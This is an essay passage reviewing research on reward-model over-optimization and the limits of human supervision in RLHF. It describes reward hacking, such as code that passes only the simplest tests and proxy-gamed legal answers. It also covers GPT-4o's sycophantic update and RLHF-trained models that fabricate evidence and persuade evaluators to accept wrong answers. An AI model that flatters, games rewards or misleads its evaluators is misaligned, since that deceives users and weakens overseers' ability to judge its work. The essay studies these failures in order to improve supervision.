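The proof assumes that each response's quality is independent of the others', so comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, however similar. T-REX, by contrast, succeeded by recognizing the same signs of progress in new situations. Real reward models do generalize, so their true ceiling could be higher. Aouad and colleagues' experiments nonetheless followed the predicted pattern. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root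 of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%. The experiments selected among up to 8,192 existing responses, without using human judges or training the language model, so whether the law holds for actual RLHF remains open.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. Over about 15,000 scored responses, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The true reward gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

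On 320 new questions, however, the share of correct answers fell from 50% before training to 7.2% afterward, because the model mostly stopped answering. The share of recognizable answers fell from 90% to 10.9%. Wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 3.7%, so the average true reward dropped only from 0.10 to 0.035, even though the model had become almost useless.

The responses probably ran out of room before reaching the answer. They were limited to 256 tokens, and the model had to put its answer at the end. Because the proxy rewarded length, responses grew from about 136 tokens to about 250. Sahoo and Shenk could not rule out that the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. A longer limit at test time would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment does show that text can become more like professional writing on the surface while losing the answer the reader needed.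 It doesn't show that rewards learned from people fail this way, because Sahoo and Shenk built the proxy by hand.

### When a rare error is very large

Whether the KL penalty can limit reward errors depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

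Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t². One response in a million then scores above 1,000. A model that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise writes as before, gains at least 10 points on average. The KL divergence is only

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}} + 0.99\,\ln 0.99 \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

A model that gave responses scoring above a million just once in 100,000 times would raise its average score by 10 points, while its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.00015 nats. If those scores are errors, readers gain nothing, because nearly all the responses are unchanged and the rest may be nonsense. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, getting the same gain by giving responses above 1,000 points 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats, which the KL penalty would easily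 prevent.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They therefore tested which kind of tail actual reward models have. In one test, they used Starling 7B-alpha, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal.

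Kwa and colleagues also ran a program that searches for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. For these reward models, at least, there doesn't seem to be a way to get an enormous reward while staying close to the original model. Future reward models could differ, and light-tailed reward errors don't guarantee good results unless the errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably do depend on quality in practice, and the declines in the earlier experiments also suggest this.

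In the theorem's heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence from the reference model can be tiny even when one response in a hundred is unlike anything a person would write. A small average distance from the reference model therefore can't rule out such responses.

### Aiming for the human score

If the danger lies in scores above those in the data, developers could stop trying to exceed them. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training a model to match the reward of a demonstration instead of maximizing the reward. For a prompt x, a response y and a demonstration y_d, their objective is

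$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x,y) = -\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y_d)\bigr)^2$$

Reward calibration from demonstration (RCfD) favors responses whose reward scores are close to a demonstration's. If the demonstration scores 2, a response that also scores 2 gets the maximum RCfD reward of 0, and responses that score 1 and 3 both get −1. The model doesn't have to copy the demonstration's words.

Rita and colleagues tried this on three tasks, starting from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The first was to continue Wikipedia articles, with a reward equal to the average log-probability of the text under the original model. The second was to complete positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. The third was to summarize Reddit posts, with an OpenAssistant reward model scoring the summaries. The table compares the demonstrations, models that maximized the reward without a KL penalty, and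 models that used RCfD. Naturalness is how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model classified the text as natural or human-written.

| Task | Reward: demonstrations | Maximized | RCfD | Naturalness: demonstrations | Maximized | RCfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | −1.95 | −0.19 | −1.94 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Movie reviews | 2.01 | 2.96 | 1.97 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
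| Summaries | 4.14 | 5.64 | 4.17 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On two of the tasks, maximizing the reward ruined the text. When asked to continue an article about the Alexander Briggs House, a historic house in Illinois, the model wrote that "The house's design was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House" and then repeated the article's opening again and again. Each sentence could appear in an encyclopedia, but no person would write the whole passage. This reward was not learned from preferences, so the example illustrates maximizing a score in general. The movie review task is closer to RLHF because its classifier was trained on labeled human reviews. The classifier rated the unpenalized model's reviews positive 94% of the time, the same rate as for human reviews, but the model's reviews almost never passed as human.

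RCfD prevented the collapse, and its movie reviews were nearly as natural as the human ones. The same training method produced good text when it aimed for the human score and bad text when it aimed for the highest possible score, which supports the worry that reward scores are unreliable beyond the data they were learned from.

The other results show that a score above the demonstrations isn't always a bad sign. On movie reviews, a light KL penalty brought the average reward to 2.52, well above the human 2.01, with a naturalness of 0.74. On summaries, the model trained without a penalty scored far above the demonstrations and remained natural, which Rita and colleagues attribute to a better reward model. But the naturalness ratings for summaries may be too high. The judge also rated the untrained model's summaries as more natural than the demonstrations, at 0.94 against 0.80, and Rita and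 colleagues consider such ratings useful mainly for detecting extreme failures. The demonstrations were also the winners of comparisons between two generated summaries, not ordinary human writing.

Very different texts can earn the same reward, so an equal score doesn't prove that a model writes like a person. The RCfD summaries earned almost exactly the same reward as the demonstrations, but they averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the demonstrations. The summaries shrank to 39 tokens only when Rita and colleagues added length as a second reward.

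The method also limits how good a model can become, because it penalizes a response that is truly better than the demonstration just as much as one that is worse by the same amount. Labelers preferred the summaries written by Stiennon and colleagues' model to the posters' own, and a model trained to match the posters' scores would be penalized for that improvement. Better demonstrations raise the limit, but it is always the demonstrators' score. Maximizing the reward has no such limit, but it also lacks this method's protection against high scores that can't be trusted.

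### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Reward errors have also affected ChatGPT users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it praised and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's responses supportive but insincere. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it added that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

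User ratings contributed to the flattery. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so ratings were probably not the only cause.

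OpenAI released the new model after automatic evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

Flattery, unlike the garbled Reddit summaries, is something people write, so a reward error need not push text outside the human range. Users may also have given high ratings to something they did not want in the long run. If so, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have had the same fault.

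A higher reward score than human text receives does not establish that a model's output is better, because the score is the sum of quality and error (r = q + e). A one-point advantage could be a one-point gain in quality with no error, or a two-point loss in quality offset by three points of error. The size of the advantage doesn't help much in distinguishing these cases, since Rita and colleagues' highest-scoring summaries read well and their highest-scoring movie reviews did not. Distinguishing them requires evidence other than the reward, such as the judgment of readers who have time to notice what is wrong.

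## Whether human data can still supervise outputs that score above it

People supervise language models with three kinds of data, each with a different limit. Demonstrations stop helping when the model already writes as well as the people it would imitate, and comparisons when people can no longer tell which of two outputs is better. Checks of a fact or a result, such as a test that a program must pass, work however well the model writes, as long as someone knows the right answer or can recognize it.

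### Imitating text that scores lower

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model gives every response the same probability as the demonstrators do, so its average score then equals theirs. Suppose human answers to a prompt score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model already averages 2. Training it to imitate all the human answers would pull its average down toward 0.

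A developer could keep only the human answers that score above the model's average. If human scores follow a normal distribution, this is what remains:

| Model's average score | Human answers that score higher | Average score of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 3.28 |

At a model average of 3, the developer would have to collect about 740 human answers to find one worth imitating, and that answer would typically beat the model by only 0.28 points. Human demonstrations could therefore still help at this level, but finding useful ones would be very expensive.

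This calculation assumes that lower-scoring writing is worse, which isn't always true. Trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study liked GPT-4o's text more after the model had learned to imitate celebrated authors. GPT-4o had already been through preference training, so imitating people who write well enough can probably still improve such a model.

For *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers set aside millions of outside examples and fine-tuned the model on 27,540 answers written by ordinary annotators from their own vendors. They compared 180 of the human answers with samples from the fine-tuned model and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. They then put more of their annotation effort into comparing model outputs, and eventually collected over 1.4 million comparisons.

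The researchers also replaced human demonstrations with the largest model's best answers, selected by best-of-n sampling, and fine-tuned the model on them. The quality of human demonstrations then no longer limits the model, but the new examples are only as good as the reward model's choices. This training can also make a model lose abilities it had learned. The third version learned only from the second version's samples and became worse at rhyming poems, which the researchers fixed by adding the best samples from earlier versions.

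According to Lambert, developers who buy human-written material now mainly want prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and human work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. On those tasks, a good human answer may still be better than the model's.

### Self-play that stops at its examples

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, tried to improve a model further with a fixed set of demonstrations. Their method, SPIN, has the model answer each prompt in the set, then trains it to prefer the demonstration to its own answer. The loss is essentially DPO's, with the demonstration as the winner, the model's answer as the loser and the previous version of the model as the reference. Each new version of the model then writes the losing answers for the next round.

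Nobody judges the pairs, because the method assumes that the demonstration is always better. Chen and colleagues proved what this leads to. If p_data is the distribution of demonstrations, p_t is the model after t rounds, and λ sets the size of each step, then the ideal next version is

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

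Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one. The demonstrators give the good answer 80% of the time, and the model gives it 40% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share of good answers rises to 62% after one round, 72% after two and 76% after three. When the model matches the demonstrators, the ratio in the brackets is 1 and training changes nothing. A model that starts with 95% good answers drops to 90% after one round and 86% after two, because the method reduces any difference from the demonstrators, even when the model is better.

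In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1. More epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data added less than 1 point. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human data limits how well the model can perform, and suggest using a target that changes during training to overcome that limit.

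However, the demonstrations in their experiment came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models had written, so the experiment did not test a human ceiling. In one example, a user asks how commuters in Southampton travel, and the starting model invents percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. The demonstration opens with a typical chatbot disclaimer about having no access to current data, and after one round of SPIN the model opens in much the same way. The benchmarks also measured knowledge and reasoning rather than writing. The results show that a model can learn more from examples that are better than its own answers, but they don't show whether human examples would have been better than a chatbot's.

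### Judging what one could not write

The argument for comparisons is that people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. *Llama 2* adds that the quality of annotators' writing varies widely, so a model that imitates them also learns from their worst work. Their judgments probably vary less, so a reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores. Low-scoring answers gradually disappeared over successive versions of the model.

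This supports using comparisons to remove bad answers. It is weaker evidence that people can steer a model beyond the best human writing, where both answers are good and differ only slightly. Meta asked its annotators how much better their chosen answer was. On the helpfulness data, the reward model agreed with the annotators 80.7% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they called the difference negligible or were unsure.

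Small differences also take many more judgments to establish. When the reward gap is 1 point, 73% of people choose the better answer, and about 34 judgments give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. When the gap is 0.1 points, only 52.5% choose the better answer, and it takes about 3,100 judgments to have the same chance. If errors are random, enough comparisons can still detect a gap of any size, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

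Some labeling errors are close to random. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons. For about a quarter of the pairs, the models' average score favored the answer the human labeler had rejected. In one pair, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeler preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data where the average least favored the labeler's choice did worse on new comparisons than guessing. Developers can find many such mistakes and correct or discard them.

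Errors that labelers share are harder to remove because collecting more judgments only confirms them. Lambert mentions several such errors, such as being swayed too much by the beginning of an answer, liking answers that agree with them, and letting length and formatting affect the choice. One open question is whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since someone else may be less easily flattered.

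### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval can make people worse at judging its outputs. In one task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Correctness could be checked in both tasks because several people without a time limit had established the right answers about the stories, and the coding problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

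Wen and colleagues trained two story models. One used a reward learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and the other used a general reward learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. This proxy's correlation with the evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

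Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
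|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators used the full three minutes on stories before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

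The trained story models argued more consistently and fabricated more convincing evidence. One wrongly claimed that open-access publishing would bring publishers more money and supported this with invented quotations full of economic figures. An evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, with fewer separate functions. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but was easier to recognize as wrong.

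Adding evaluators would not solve this problem, because when most people would approve a wrong answer, a majority vote is more likely to approve it than a single person is. Before training with the general reward, an evaluator approved a wrong story answer 46.7% of the time. If five people judged independently, and each had that same chance of approving any wrong answer, a majority would approve 44% of the wrong answers. After training, the individual rate was 70.2%, and under the same assumptions a majority would approve 84%.

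The story task was very hard for the evaluators. Reading 5,000 tokens in three minutes requires a pace of about 1,250 words a minute, roughly five times normal. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### A replication with the whole story

The training had a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified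 86 to 88% as insufficient.

A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better. In the rerun of the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the language model and the general reward model the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the reasoning probably explains why accuracy stopped falling.

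Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They point out that common training software also shortens long inputs and many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but acknowledge that intention is a matter of degree.

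The reply makes a reasonable point about hurried human judges, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The experiment shows that optimization can produce persuasive wrong answers when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. It doesn't show that RLHF usually does this. The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation.

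The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. With only ten evaluators, the evidence that their error rate rose is fairly weak (p = 0.049). Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the proxies. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the choice of reward made a large difference, even if the training had other faults.

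### Asking again about the current model's outputs

The error in a reward score, r − q, has two sources: the reward model can predict people's judgments badly, and the people can be wrong. If h is the score that would match people's judgments, then

$$r = q + (h - q) + (r - h)$$

The last term is the reward model's error in predicting people's preferences, which grows when the language model starts to write things that nobody has compared. Iterated RLHF is meant to reduce this error. After each round of training, people compare the new model's outputs, developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the language model is trained again with the updated reward model. Meta did this for five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, collecting comparisons in weekly batches, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs from a newer model.

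In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how much this helps. Their language model had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges and supplied new comparisons for 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds.

After a single round, the language model's score from the simulated judge collapsed and became negative once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the same supervised model still scored above zero at that distance. Reward models trained on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, partly because they had four times as much data. But models also improved when the reward model used only the latest batch, so fresh comparisons help even without a larger dataset.

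Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the supervised model worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, the model did not recover from early over-optimization even with better reward models, and its average score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

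The simulated judge was right by definition, so the experiment had no h − q term. It shows that new comparisons can keep a reward model close to its judges, but not whether the judges stay accurate as the language model improves. If people approve persuasive mistakes, retraining on their new judgments will lead the reward model to score those mistakes highly too.

Fresh human comparisons are also slow and expensive to collect. *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (Krishna and Sahoo, 2024) searched 75,000 old comparisons for the 2,000 whose responses most resembled the current model's outputs, and retrained the reward model on those. It tested four ways of choosing the comparisons, using a small GPT-2 model. Another language model judged the results after two rounds. Two of the four resulting models each won 55% of the time against a model whose reward came from all 75,000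 comparisons, and the other two won 41%. The approach also depends on finding old responses that resemble the new ones, which becomes harder as the model's outputs grow less like the old data.

### Updating the reward model without new judgments

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every training step without new human labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the language model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that the language model computes while processing a response. They had found that two responses with the same human label tend to have more similar hidden states than two with different labels, especially in the later layers, so the hidden states carry some information about preferences.

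At each step, the language model generates several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is then labeled as preferred over the lowest-scoring one. The method uses these pairs to retrain only the small part of the reward model that combines the hidden states with its own representation of the text. Another loss term pushes the scores of similar responses apart.

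With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chatbot answers, from 30.2% to 38.2%. With a smaller model that summarizes Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The hidden states seem to matter, because retraining only the reward model's output layer gave 31.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% for the original to 78.6%.

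These are substantial gains for a method that collects no new judgments. But the reward model learns from its own rankings, so when it ranks a bad response first, the new comparison repeats the mistake. The hidden states can help it apply existing preferences to unfamiliar responses, but they can't show what people would think of a kind of response they have never judged. The evaluation doesn't show this either, because it relied on automatic judges and an existing set of preferences.

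### Checks, critiques and weaker supervisors

Checking results avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't depend on how an answer reads. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods, which are running a program against tests and using software to compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. People still supervise by writing the tests and solutions, but the model can produce better work than theirs. For example, a person who writes thorough tests for a sorting program can recognize a faster program than they could have written.

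Even an objective check is limited by what it covers. In Wen and colleagues' work, the trained model learned to write programs that passed the two simplest tests without solving the problem. Many questions also have no known answer to compare with, and checking the final answer doesn't show which step of the reasoning went wrong.

Written critiques are meant to help where no simple check exists. Some reward models now write an assessment of an answer before scoring it. In the comparisons that Liu, Xu and colleagues reviewed, these models typically did better on reasoning tasks than reward models of the same origin that produce only a score. They cost more to run, and how well they judge depends on how well the underlying model can reason about the problem. A critique could also help a human judge by pointing to a specific line or claim to check. However, Wen and colleagues note that most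 research on such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind people need help with.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a related aid, debate, on the same collection of stories. Two models argued for opposite answers before a judge who could not read the story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no such protection against invented evidence, which may be why persuasion misled the judges there but helped them in the debates.

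Weak-to-strong training is a way to test how much a capable model can learn from a poor supervisor. A weaker model labels the examples in place of people, and a stronger model learns from those labels. When Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2023, the stronger models consistently outperformed their supervisors but did worse than they could when trained on correct labels.

Whether this would carry over to human supervisors depends on what kind of mistakes they make. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of answers at random, the right label is still the most common one for every kind of question, so a student that learns the general pattern can be right almost every time. But if the mistakes all come from preferring confident answers, the labels follow that preference, and a capable student will learn it instead. The approvals that Wen and colleagues collected look more like the second case.

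AI judges could replace people altogether, but they do badly when the standard is expert judgment. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so the model was probably better than chance and almost certainly worse than people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Being better at research tasks evidently doesn't make a model better at predicting which proposals experts will favor.

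### Matters of style and matters of fact

According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), people consider RLHF particularly useful for intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. Style is a good example. If readers find one story more moving than another after reading both properly, no further fact could prove them wrong. Their judgment h in the formula above is then close to the quality q by definition.

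The remaining difference between h and q comes from asking the wrong readers or giving them too little time. Expert and general readers often disagree, and people change their minds on reflection, so a developer has to decide whose judgment to use and how long to give them. But readers can say whether a story bored them without being able to write one. For style, human comparisons can therefore supervise a model that writes better than any of its judges, as long as the judges can still notice a difference between outputs.

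Evaluators can approve of a factual claim that is false. A paragraph could convince all of them that open access raises publishers' income, even if it doesn't. To supervise such claims, people need some way to check them against evidence, such as time to read the source, a tool that verifies quotations, or a test that the answer must pass. These checks matter more as models write better, because evaluators can no longer treat fluent prose and confident reasoning as a rough sign that the writer knows the subject.

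Most answers involve both facts and style, so a single preference score lets style make up for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and good style earns up to 3. A stylish wrong answer can then score 3 and beat a correct but plain one that scores 1.5. Meta had a similar conflict between helpfulness and safety in *Llama 2*, and trained a separate reward model for each. Each model was more accurate on its own kind of data. A developer could separate facts from style in the same way, first rejecting answers that fail a factual check and then asking readers to choose among the rest. The method would still depend on how many of the claims someone can check.
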